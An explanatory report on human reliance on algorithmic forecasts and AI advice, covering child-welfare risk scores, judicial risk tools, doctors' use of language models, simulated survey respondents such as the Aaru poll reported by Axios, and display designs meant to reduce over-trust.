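Forecasts about people are harder to check than forecasts about storms, partly because decisions based on them affect the outcome. Researchers also can't ethically plant errors in the scores that child-protection workers use, but a technical fault introduced errors into those scores in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh.

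Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. It uses hundreds of items of administrative data to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove each child from home and the chance that someone will report the family again. Workers see the highest score for any child on the case. If the score for removal from home is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

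For some time, the system wrongly read certain facts about families as zero, so some of the scores it showed were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

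These workers did better than many participants in the experiments with planted errors, but they also had more information. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, including some of the facts the system had lost. Participants in the film-trivia experiment usually had no other information to compare with the AI's invented answer.

"Wrong" here means different from the score the tool should have shown, which may itself have been a poor prediction of what happened to the child. The study shows that workers often noticed when a score didn't fit the facts, but not that they could improve on a correctly calculated one. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, so workers rarely faced an extreme error.

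De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of judges in Maryland, where human mistakes had led to wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to go along with ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. People with the knowledge to spot an error may therefore still go along with it. They may check more carefully when a recommendation goes against their preferences.

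### Judges often go their own way

Many US judges receive pretrial risk scores like the one in Kentucky described earlier. Neither the drop in jail populations that supporters hoped for nor the blind deference that critics feared has happened on a large scale. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that risk scores have had a very modest effect at most and finds no evidence of over-reliance in the studies so far. Stevenson and Doleac found that the influence of the recommendations faded over time.

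This seems to conflict with Albright's finding that Kentucky's judges became considerably more lenient, but a law there had attached a recommended action to the score. Albright also measured effects in borderline cases soon after the law changed, which could be compatible with a small overall effect years later.

If the scores are more accurate than judges, small effects may reflect under-reliance rather than good judgement. Judges also differ a great deal in how often they follow the scores, and their decisions to override them can reflect prejudice as well as knowledge. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. As a result, the gap in jailing rates between Black and white defendants grew.

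*Triage Score* (2026) describes a field trial in Utah designed to measure the value of such a score more directly. Judges making the first decision about release either received a widely used risk score or didn't. They decided from written files, without a hearing, so they never saw or heard the defendant. The researchers obtained the police statements and other documents the judges had read, so they could examine what the score added to that evidence. Comparing counties before and after they adopt a tool is a much less reliable way to do this, because other things change at the same time.

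### Doctors gain from AI and are misled by it

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where the right answer already exists, and algorithm aversion in predictions of what people will do. The medical evidence fits this pattern. Much of it concerns diagnosis rather than forecasting, but doctors similarly have to decide whether to accept a model's answer.

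*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

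Doctors with AI therefore often do better than doctors without it, but not reliably better than the AI alone. These trials used written cases, which favour the AI because they remove most of the independent evidence a doctor can get in a clinic by examining the patient, asking another question or noticing that an answer doesn't sound right.

AI can also make doctors' diagnoses less accurate. Jabbour and colleagues found that this happened when the AI's recommendations were systematically biased, and that visual explanations did not remove the harm.

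*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both effects in 46 doctors. Each answered 16 questions alone and then with a language model, and average accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The model also cited sources, which doctors rated as supporting its answer or not. The ratings went with large differences in what doctors did when they and the model disagreed:

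| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong and switched to the model's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor was right and kept that answer against the model's wrong one | 92% | 35% |

When the model's answer came with a supporting source, doctors switched from a wrong answer to a right one 43 more times per 100 chances, and from a right answer to a wrong one 57 more times per 100. Suppose the model is right in a share q of the disagreements where one side is right. If the source itself caused these changes, it would help on balance when 0.43q > 0.57(1 − q), or when q is above 0.57. Citations would therefore help doctors if the model is usually right in such disagreements, but hurt them if it is right only half the time.

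The source may not have caused all of the change, because a doctor who already believes the model may be more willing to say that a source supports its answer. Still, checking citations did not protect doctors well from wrong answers in this study.

DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes a study closer to forecasting, in which an AI sorted patients with a fictitious disease into those supposedly very sensitive to a treatment and those less sensitive. The treatment actually worked equally well in both groups. Doctors saw how the patients fared but still judged it more effective for the "sensitive" group. They made the same mistake in a second experiment, where the treatment did nothing. Members of the public had done much the same in an earlier study.

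DHInsights calls this "professional laziness", but the lead researcher, Aranzazu Viñas, partly attributes it to a causal illusion, seeing a causal link that isn't there. The AI recommended more doses for the "sensitive" patients. If doctors treated that group more often, they would have seen more patients recover after treatment, even if just as many would have recovered untreated. Even attentive doctors could make that mistake unless they compared treated patients with untreated ones.

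### Skill after the help is withdrawn

Snellman's deeper worry was that a forecaster who always accepted the guidance would be unprepared when a crisis came. He compared this to asking an athlete to play in a decisive game without ever having practised. J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist, had written to him that forecasters no longer held daily discussions of the weather map, and wondered whether younger colleagues were gaining the same insight into the atmosphere.

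Some participants in the 2004 forum imagined almost the opposite, with future meteorologists as "forecast managers" who, like airline pilots, would step in only at critical moments. This would be efficient, but it would leave people only the hardest cases and remove the routine ones they would have practised on. It could work if they practised in some other way.

For many years, people mostly argued about whether using AI weakens professionals' own skills. A 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues provided some of the first evidence from a workplace. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

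A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, and we would expect one if doctors had come to depend on the AI to direct their attention. But the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI and the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. It also covered only a few months, so we can't tell from it whether the loss would grow or how quickly doctors would recover if they worked without AI again.

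Doctors may still be right to use AI even if the loss is real, because patients may benefit overall if AI helps doctors find more growths whenever it is switched on. The loss matters most when the AI is unavailable or wrong, or when only its users could notice its errors.

### Feedback, independent evidence and freedom to disagree

Three conditions seem to help professionals use forecasts well, though no study has varied all three and the evidence for each comes from different kinds of work.

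Fast feedback helps most when it compares the person with the model on the same cases. Snellman's offices received this comparison every week and improved. The doctors in the treatment experiment also saw outcomes, but they interpreted them through the AI's labels. They needed to see the recovery rates with and without treatment side by side. Feedback also has to weight rare, serious cases properly, or it will reward Forecaster A.

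Independent evidence can partly make up for slow feedback. Child-welfare workers may wait months to learn what happened to a family, if they ever do, yet many recognised faulty scores because they knew things the scores had left out. Even a conscientious worker who saw only the score would have had no reason to question it.

Freedom to disagree has the most mixed effects of the three. Workers need it to act on errors they spot, but it has also let hurricane forecasters keep issuing tracks that are less accurate than the best model's, and let some judges treat Black and white defendants differently. To find out whether overrides correct errors or introduce them, an employer has to check who was right each time, not just count the overrides. This is straightforward for a hurricane but often impossible for a defendant whom a judge kept in jail.

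## Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Simulated respondents can predict real survey results fairly well on questions that pollsters ask constantly, such as whether Americans approve of the president. On newer questions and for smaller groups, their answers can be wrong by ten percentage points or more. Unlike a forecast of what a jailed defendant would have done if released, a simulated survey can be checked by asking real people the same questions. But organisations often buy simulated surveys to avoid paying for real ones, so many probably go unchecked.

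### How developers make simulated respondents

In the simplest method, a developer describes a person's age, sex, income, education and home state to a language model and asks how that person would answer a survey question. Repeating this with a thousand or more different profiles and adding up the answers gives percentages that look like poll results. In a more ambitious method, the developer imitates a particular person by giving the model their interview or earlier survey answers and asking it to predict their answer to a new question. This is a digital twin in the strict sense, although companies also use the term for profiles that match no real person.

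*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) includes a full example of the instructions given to the language model GPT-5.4. One simulated respondent is a Black man aged 45 to 64 in South Carolina who earns less than $25,000, calls himself a very liberal independent, did not vote in 2024 and gets his news from television. The model had to answer 16 questions as this man, giving a probability for each possible answer. The researchers also told it to expect "don't know" 2–5% of the time on presidential approval and 18–35% of the time on unfamiliar policies, so some of the uncertainty in the results came from their own estimates.

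A simulated survey forecasts what a real survey would find, which is why Morris and colleagues call simulated samples "predictions, not measurements of public opinion". If many people changed their minds overnight, a real survey the next day could detect it, but a simulation would give the same answers until someone updated the model or its data.

### Why adding simulated people hardly helps

A pollster who interviews more people usually gets a more accurate result, because unusual individuals matter less in a larger sample. In a simulation, this reduces only part of the error:

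typical error = √(model's own error² + sampling error²)

Simulating more people reduces only the sampling error. For an opinion that half of people hold, that error is about 50 ÷ √n percentage points, where n is the number of people, so it is 2.2 points for 500 people and 0.7 for 5,000. If a model also overestimates support for a policy by 6 points, the typical total error with 500 simulated people is √(6² + 2.2²), or 6.4 points. With 5,000 or even a million, it is 6.0.

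Morris and colleagues found much the same in practice. Increasing their sample from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7. All the simulated people came from the same model and shared its mistakes, so a margin of error calculated from the sample size would be misleading.

Real surveys also have errors that more interviews cannot fix. Only about 0.5–2% of Americans respond when a pollster calls or texts, and they may differ from everyone else. Simulations that learn from surveys can have the same problem.

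### The simulated poll in Axios

On 19 March 2026, the news site Axios reported in a story about maternal health that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. Aaru, a New York start-up that simulates people with AI, produced the finding without asking any real people.

The nonprofit Heartland Forward commissioned the research for its *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) as part of a campaign to reduce deaths among mothers. The poll reports that 52.6% of respondents trust physicians, 52.1% trust nurses, and nearly 60% had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth or were close to someone who had. It refers to "respondents" throughout and explains only at the end that Aaru simulated thousands of individuals using real demographic and behavioural data. Simulated people have no pregnancies or relatives, so the complications figure can only be an estimate of what real people would report.

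The press release from Heartland Forward (2026) described the work as "new national research" that revealed a "massive, bipartisan groundswell of support" for reform. Weatherby and Recht explain in their New York Times essay, *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, that clicking through the links in the Axios story, *Olivia Walton* (2026), revealed that the research was a simulation. Axios then added an editor's note saying that it had updated the story "to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm". The New Statesman (2026) attributes the criticism that followed partly to the missing label.

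The note corrected only the description of the source. The figure may be roughly right, but readers had no way to know that it was a forecast. Later coverage also included simulated figures from the project. On 31 March, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) credited the nonprofit with finding that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious issue. Published figures like these can influence the opinions they are supposed to describe.

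The document's figures for particular groups are riskier to rely on than its figure about doctors, because simulations have often estimated opinion within groups poorly. The document reports that 51.1% of Black respondents were extremely concerned about maternal mortality, compared with 28.8% of white respondents, and it also compares concern across states. A health campaign might use such figures to decide where to spend money.

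### What developers and Gallup have found

Heartland Forward's document calls Aaru's data "exceptionally accurate" but gives no error figures. Other developers have published more evidence. An article on AI and public opinion from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy cites a Stanford study in which simulations built from in-depth interviews with more than 1,000 people predicted those people's survey answers with 85% accuracy.

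The overview *AI-generated survey data* notes that the 85% figure is a normalised accuracy. The researchers divided the simulations' accuracy by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, for example, a normalised accuracy of 85% would mean that the simulations matched 68% of their answers. The adjustment is reasonable, since no model can be expected to match people's answers more consistently than they do themselves, but calling the simulations "85% accurate" overstates how many answers they got right.

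A British study compared simulated people from the company Electric Twin with 7,755 real participants recruited through seven online services. *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the simulation's results fell within the range of the human samples on most questions. Electric Twin funded the study and both of the study's authors hold shares in the company, although they registered their plans in advance.

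Falling within this range could be an easy test to pass, because voting intention differed by as much as 20 points between the human samples. If one sample put a party on 25% and another put it on 45%, any simulated figure in between would pass. Adjusting the samples for differences such as age and education removed more than 80% of the variation between them, so a comparison with the adjusted results would be much stricter. The study still shows that cheap online surveys can be unreliable too, which matters to a company choosing between such a survey and a simulation.

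The polling company Gallup is testing simulated respondents with Simile, a company whose founders include researchers behind the Stanford work. Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel gave in-depth interviews, which Simile uses to build the simulations. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, report that early results were close enough to real answers to justify more research, particularly on topics the interviews had covered. They give no error figures.

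Gallup plans to measure how quickly accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics and as the interviews get older. It says it will not use simulations for its published estimates of public opinion or present them as human responses. Marlar and Ritter see more promise in using them to test survey questions before asking real people. They also suggest modelling hard-to-reach groups, but this is riskier because there are fewer real answers from those groups to check the model against.

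### Verasight's four experiments

The most detailed critical evidence comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in simulations failing. Over about a year ending in June 2026, it ran four experiments comparing simulated answers with its own survey results.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini received the traits of 1,500 real respondents. Its estimate of Donald Trump's approval rating was only about four points off, but its estimates for Black and Hispanic respondents were off by about 15 points on average. On an unfamiliar question about housing rules, the model was wrong about which side was more popular and almost never answered "don't know". The second experiment added voting records, another political attitude and a newer model, and predictions improved on some questions but got worse on others.

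The third covered 52 questions on subjects including health, education and technology, and the average error was 14.5 points. According to Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, people in polling and market research submitted the questions, which makes it less likely that Verasight chose ones it expected the model to fail.

For the fourth, Morris and colleagues tried to build the best simulation they could. They took 1,000 profiles from census data and used about 15,000 survey interviews to estimate each simulated person's politics. The average error fell to 6.6 points, but it varied widely between questions:

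| Question | Average error per possible answer (points) | Simulated people who would have to change their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress would you vote for? | 1.8 | 3% |
| Do you approve of Trump's performance? | 2.1 | 3% |
| Should all undocumented immigrants be deported? | 9.2 | 14% |
| Would you consider a candidate from a new party? | 10.1 | 25% |
| How should Congress balance taxes and spending? | 11.0 | 22% |
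| How much have you heard about the US strike in Venezuela? | 12.8 | 32% |

The last column shows the share of simulated people who would have to switch answers to match the real survey. It equals the average error times the number of possible answers, divided by two because each misplaced person makes one answer too common and another too rare. On the Venezuela question, which had five possible answers, almost a third of the simulated people would have to switch.

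On the first two questions, the simulation was about as accurate as a real poll of 1,000 people. Party loyalty largely determines the answers to both, and the model could learn from thousands of published polls. It did worse on recent events, policy trade-offs and subjects many people have no settled view on. Simulations therefore tend to do best on questions that other polls have already answered.

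Asking the model to reason through each profile before answering cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Combining GPT with Claude, another company's model, left the error almost unchanged, which would be expected if the two models make similar mistakes. Giving the simulated people current news made most answers worse, because the people all moved towards the same view.

These experiments show the limits of the methods Verasight tried. A company with better data might do better, and it could make a convincing case by publishing its forecasts before anyone runs the real survey.

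### Errors about groups and the spread of opinion

An accurate national average can hide large errors about groups. In Verasight's fourth experiment, the average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, about twice the national error. The simulation made both parties too moderate, so many of the errors cancelled out in the national average.

Suppose 5% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans really support a policy, while a simulation estimates 19% and 76%. If the parties are the same size, real support is 46.5% and simulated support is 47.5%. The overall figure is only one point off, but a campaign that used the simulation to choose its audience would greatly overestimate support among Democrats.

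The Pew Research Center also tested simulated respondents. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, whereas Verasight's simulation made party differences too small.

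Both errors could depend on how the model gives its answers. Suppose 70 of 100 people with the same profile support a policy. A model that always picks the most likely answer would predict that all 100 support it. A model that gives probabilities could correctly report 70%, but if it infers too little from the profile, it might report 55% and make the group look more divided than it is. In Verasight's first experiment, the model had to choose an answer, and it exaggerated support for both sides of the housing question. The fourth experiment used probabilities.

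Simulated respondents can also mislead researchers who want to know why people disagree. *AI-generated survey data* summarises a study of an early version of ChatGPT in which 48% of the estimated relationships between people's traits and their opinions differed significantly from those in real data, and about a third of those went in the opposite direction. Simulated experiments seem more promising. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes earlier research in which language models often predicted the direction of an experiment's effect but tended to overestimate its size.

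### A test on the 2026 Senate elections

A language model may have seen the results of an old survey in its training data, so predicting them proves little. Verasight avoided this problem in its most recent test by forecasting 14 US Senate races five weeks before the November 2026 elections. It used 1,000 simulated people per state and a newer OpenAI model.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares these forecasts with polling averages from the same day. The simulation's typical error in the gap between the two main candidates was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the polls. The simulation was right about the winner in 9 of the 14 races, and the polls were right in 10. The simulation was least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose party loyalties are less useful for predicting their votes.

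The simulation was less accurate than the polls, but by less than the title suggests. Both methods overestimated the Republicans, by an average of 5.7 points for the simulation and 3.8 for the polls. Removing this lean leaves a typical error of 6.0 points for the simulation (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and 5.1 for the polls. The lean matters to anyone using the forecasts, but it largely reflects a single election, so we can't tell which method will lean further next time. Fourteen races are also too few to be confident about the remaining 0.9-point difference.

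Elections are a favourable test because a model can infer a great deal from candidates' parties. The result is therefore not evidence that a simulation would match a real survey as closely on a new health policy.

### Why believable dialogue is weak evidence

Simulated people can also hold conversations. An official might ask one why she opposes a new bus route and hear about her early shifts and her mother's hospital appointments. Such answers could lead the official to overestimate how well the simulation represents the neighbourhood.

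Language models learn to produce plausible text, so they can write a convincing conversation even if they are badly wrong about how many people hold each view. Suppose half of 200 simulations are valid, and 95 of the valid ones and 90 of the invalid ones produce believable dialogue. Believable dialogue would then raise the chance that a simulation is valid only from 50% to about 51%.

Stereotypes can also sound realistic because they match what the listener expects. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, note that researchers struggle to make simulated people behave realistically rather than stereotypically. The bus passenger's story might still help the official by raising a problem worth asking real passengers about, but it cannot show how many passengers have that problem.

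### Conditions for using simulations in policy

Luo and colleagues argue that simulations should inform important policy decisions only if developers and officials meet three conditions. Accuracy alone would not be enough, because an accurate simulation can also do harm. A government could use a model of immigrants' behaviour to design better services for them or to find the most effective way to deport them.

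Luo and colleagues' first condition is that nobody treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Past discrimination affects the data that developers use to build and check these models. For example, if officials have turned immigrants away from a housing programme for years, a model may correctly predict that few will apply, which makes it seem that immigrants don't need housing. Luo and colleagues want developers to check results against what the community reports and to disclose what the model cannot capture. Developers who can't do this should exclude the group and say so prominently. Otherwise, a doubtful estimate may enter the official record and become the standard for later models.

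The second condition is that the people being simulated should take part in making the simulation. They should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model. Later, they should get the results in plain language and a formal chance to dispute them. Luo and colleagues do not think asking for comments on a finished simulation is enough, because earlier choices can make a political disagreement look like a technical question.

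The third condition is accountability. The official record should show who commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and checked its results. The organisation that paid for the simulation should not control the checking. People affected by a decision need a way to challenge it. Luo and colleagues also call for public reports on how developers built and tested each simulation, and on its later successes and failures. Heartland Forward's document names Aaru but describes no independent test of the results.

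The case for using simulations sooner is that officials often have to act before they can run a survey. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy suggests using them to test new policy ideas and get an early sense of how people might react, as a starting point for further work. If the alternative is an official's guess, even a rough forecast could help, and ignoring it could be under-reliance.

Meeting all the conditions could also cost as much as a survey. If officials have to consult a community about the design, the results and their meaning, they could ask about the policy at the same time. Requiring all the conditions before every exploratory use would make little sense. A simulation that helps a researcher find a confusing survey question does little damage if it is wrong, because real people will still answer the survey.

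The conditions are much easier to justify when no survey will follow and the simulation will help decide who gets a service. Early uses can also lead to this situation. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy warns that organisations may hold fewer interviews and focus groups once they can simulate the public's response. They would then have less evidence for noticing when the simulation no longer matches what people think.

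## Which displays and procedures reduce over-trust?

Several measures make people follow fewer wrong forecasts, but they can also make people reject more correct ones, so overall accuracy may barely change. In the most promising procedure, a person and a model judge each case separately, and a second person settles disagreements. This leads to more accurate decisions than showing people the model's advice, mainly because more of the model's correct answers are accepted, although more of its wrong answers are accepted too.

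Most of the evidence comes from questions with known answers, as in the experiments with planted errors, and not from real forecasts.

### Why less over-reliance can mean more mistakes

To judge a measure against over-trust, we need to know how much it reduces over-reliance and how much it increases under-reliance. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no flood forecasts and gets 80 right. A new warning on the screen then makes the flood officer more sceptical of all of them:

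| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecasts the officer follows (of 20) | 14 | 8 |
| Right forecasts the officer rejects (of 80) | 8 | 20 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 72 |

Over-reliance falls from 70% of the wrong forecasts to 40%, so a study that measured nothing else would call the warning a success. But under-reliance rises from 10% of the right forecasts to 25%, and the officer makes six more mistakes than before. If q is the share of forecasts that are right, the change in accuracy is

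(1 − q) × fall in over-reliance − q × rise in under-reliance

Here that is 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 15 = −6 percentage points. For the result to be positive, over-reliance has to fall by more than four points for every point that under-reliance rises if the model is right 80% of the time, but by only slightly more than one point if it is right half the time. Experiments in which the AI is often wrong therefore make scepticism look more useful than it would be with a more accurate model.

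Like the earlier break-even calculations, this formula weights all mistakes equally, so it would not suit an officer who would rather close ten roads unnecessarily than miss one flood.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing procedures require people to think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" interrupt hasty decisions, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

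Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forcing designs by asking 199 people to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographed meals and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In the three forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Results for these three did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

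| Participants who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance on this choice from 64% to 48% but made no significant difference to total accuracy. The middle row, which follows from the other two if the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, suggests why. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right, which happened three times as often. Even with forcing, people did far worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had never seen its suggestions.

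Results are worse for a task closer to forecasting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking, who may need the help most.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the model's prediction has a benefit that these scores don't measure. It creates the record an employer needs to tell whether they deferred to the model or already agreed with it.

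A more drastic option is to withhold the recommendation. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, while others could only use the AI to explore the evidence and its uncertainty. Those who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those given a bare recommendation, and accuracy did not differ significantly.

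The recommendations did make people readier to say that a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this with a threshold from signal detection theory, a way of separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes":

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A threshold of 0 means the person leans neither way, and a positive threshold means they lean towards "no". The threshold was about 1.16 without AI. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring lowered it by 0.09, a difference that could be due to chance.

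Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and warn that it could lead to false accusations in a criminal investigation. However, people without AI already leaned strongly towards "no", so the recommendations moved answers closer to neutral. Whether the shift does harm depends on whether a wrong "yes" is worse than a wrong "no".

### Explanations that are hard to check

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though it should help people reject that answer by exposing the bad reasoning behind it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions.

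Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance only when checking the answer takes less effort than working it out independently. This was the pattern across five studies with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* summarises. A route drawn through a maze is easy to check in this way, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations of forecasts are not. FutureSearch gave four orderly reasons for its 7% forecast about colds, but a reader would have had to redo much of the forecasting to know whether 7% was right, rather than 3% or 20%.

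Another approach is to show reasons why the AI might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which these counter-explanations reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. But showing them with every forecast, including the good ones, could easily increase under-reliance. The paper therefore proposes showing them only when a user's trust is high.

### Showing the evidence

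A system can also show the documents behind its answer so that people can judge it themselves. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to check eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI labelled each claim true or false and gave a certainty level. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

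Participants used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference to either rate. Participants said they relied most on the evidence, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that put the evidence behind a link to another site, only 10–28% clicked, so showing the evidence on the same screen probably makes people more likely to open it.

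The explanations reduced how much people read. With an explanation, 55–57% of participants opened every document, compared with 83% without one.

These results are encouraging, but every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. Participants could also choose to do more research without penalty. In a real newsroom or hospital, checking 27% of the right answers further would take a lot of time.

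Evidence can mislead people too. In the study of 46 doctors described earlier, those who thought a source supported the model's wrong answer usually abandoned their own correct answer. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability. People could likewise trust a forecast more because it has a page of figures beneath it.

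### Probabilities, ranges and track records

A forecast given as a single number doesn't show how far off it might be. The nurse in the earlier example, whose own forecasts of patient numbers typically miss by 10, needs to know the model's typical error to decide how much weight to give it. If the nurse's errors and the model's are unrelated, the best weight on the model is 0.8 when it typically misses by 5 and 0.2 when it typically misses by 20. A display can show this difference by replacing "40 patients" with "35 to 45" in the first case and "20 to 60" in the second.

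People respond to stated confidence. *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on interface design, found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. A chart of the AI's past performance probably led people to rely on it more even when it was wrong. But Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding a confidence figure to an explanation.

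The benefit of showing a model's confidence depends on whether that confidence is calibrated. Warren and colleagues deliberately made an AI's stated certainty unrelated to whether it was right. People had no way to discover this, and they used 63% of its high-certainty verdicts but only 47% of its low-certainty ones.

The wording of a track record may also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI gave advice on 60 images and was wrong on 10, all of which had the same mix of colours. Students who read nothing about the AI's record made mistakes on 29% of those ten images, compared with 20% for students who read that it was right 80% of the time and 13% for those who read that it was wrong 20% of the time. The difference between the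 two wordings could be chance, but during the second half of the AI's advice, those who read how often it was wrong clearly did better than those who read nothing.

None of this made students less accurate on the other 50 images, but the images were easy. Students could see which colour was more common, so they could ignore good advice and still answer correctly. The result may not carry over to a forecast of next year's sales, where someone who ignores good advice has much less other information to use.

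An overall error rate also doesn't show which answers are wrong. Knowing that the AI failed on one particular mix of colours would have helped students more, just as knowing that the European AI model underestimated strong winds helped hurricane forecasters.

### Describing a risk without recommending an action

Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions when a law added a recommended action to a risk score they already had. Leaving out the recommendation should therefore weaken a model's influence, and an experiment in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that it does.

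The 954 participants, 438 of them clinicians, read about calls to a crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Some received advice from a language model that the researchers had biased to suggest the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation to call the police or a flag that the call carried a risk of violence. Others received the same two kinds of message from an unbiased model.

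Participants without AI showed no significant bias. Both clinicians and non-experts became more likely to call the police for Black and Muslim men when they saw the biased model's recommendations, but not when they saw its flags.

But flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. The table shows how much a suggestion of police help multiplied the odds that someone would call the police, where 1 means it had no effect:

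| | Unbiased model: recommendation | Unbiased model: flag | Biased model: recommendation | Biased model: flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 1.57 | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 1.18 | 3.82 | 0.99 |

If clinicians would otherwise call the police in 40% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.74 raises this to about 65%, and one of 1.57 raises it to 51%. Neither model's flags had a detectable effect on non-experts, so the flags protected them from bad advice largely by making all advice ineffective. The experiment had no correct answers to compare decisions with, so we can't tell how many good decisions this prevented.

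Experts may lose less than weaker players when a model points to a problem without giving the answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players play full games with help from a very accurate AI. At critical moments, the AI either revealed the best move or only signalled that the moment was important. Revealing the move helped more with that move, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. The signal alone improved both the immediate move and later ones. It gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of a revealed move, while weaker players gained less.

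Both kinds of help were better than none. For example, a weather service could show experienced forecasters which storms need attention, but tell the public directly to leave.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

All of these measures leave a person to decide whether to believe the model. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure that avoids this problem, the hybrid confirmation tree:

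1. A person and a model each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without the model's advice, and this settles it.

The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and a model, but the second person works only when their vote could change the outcome.

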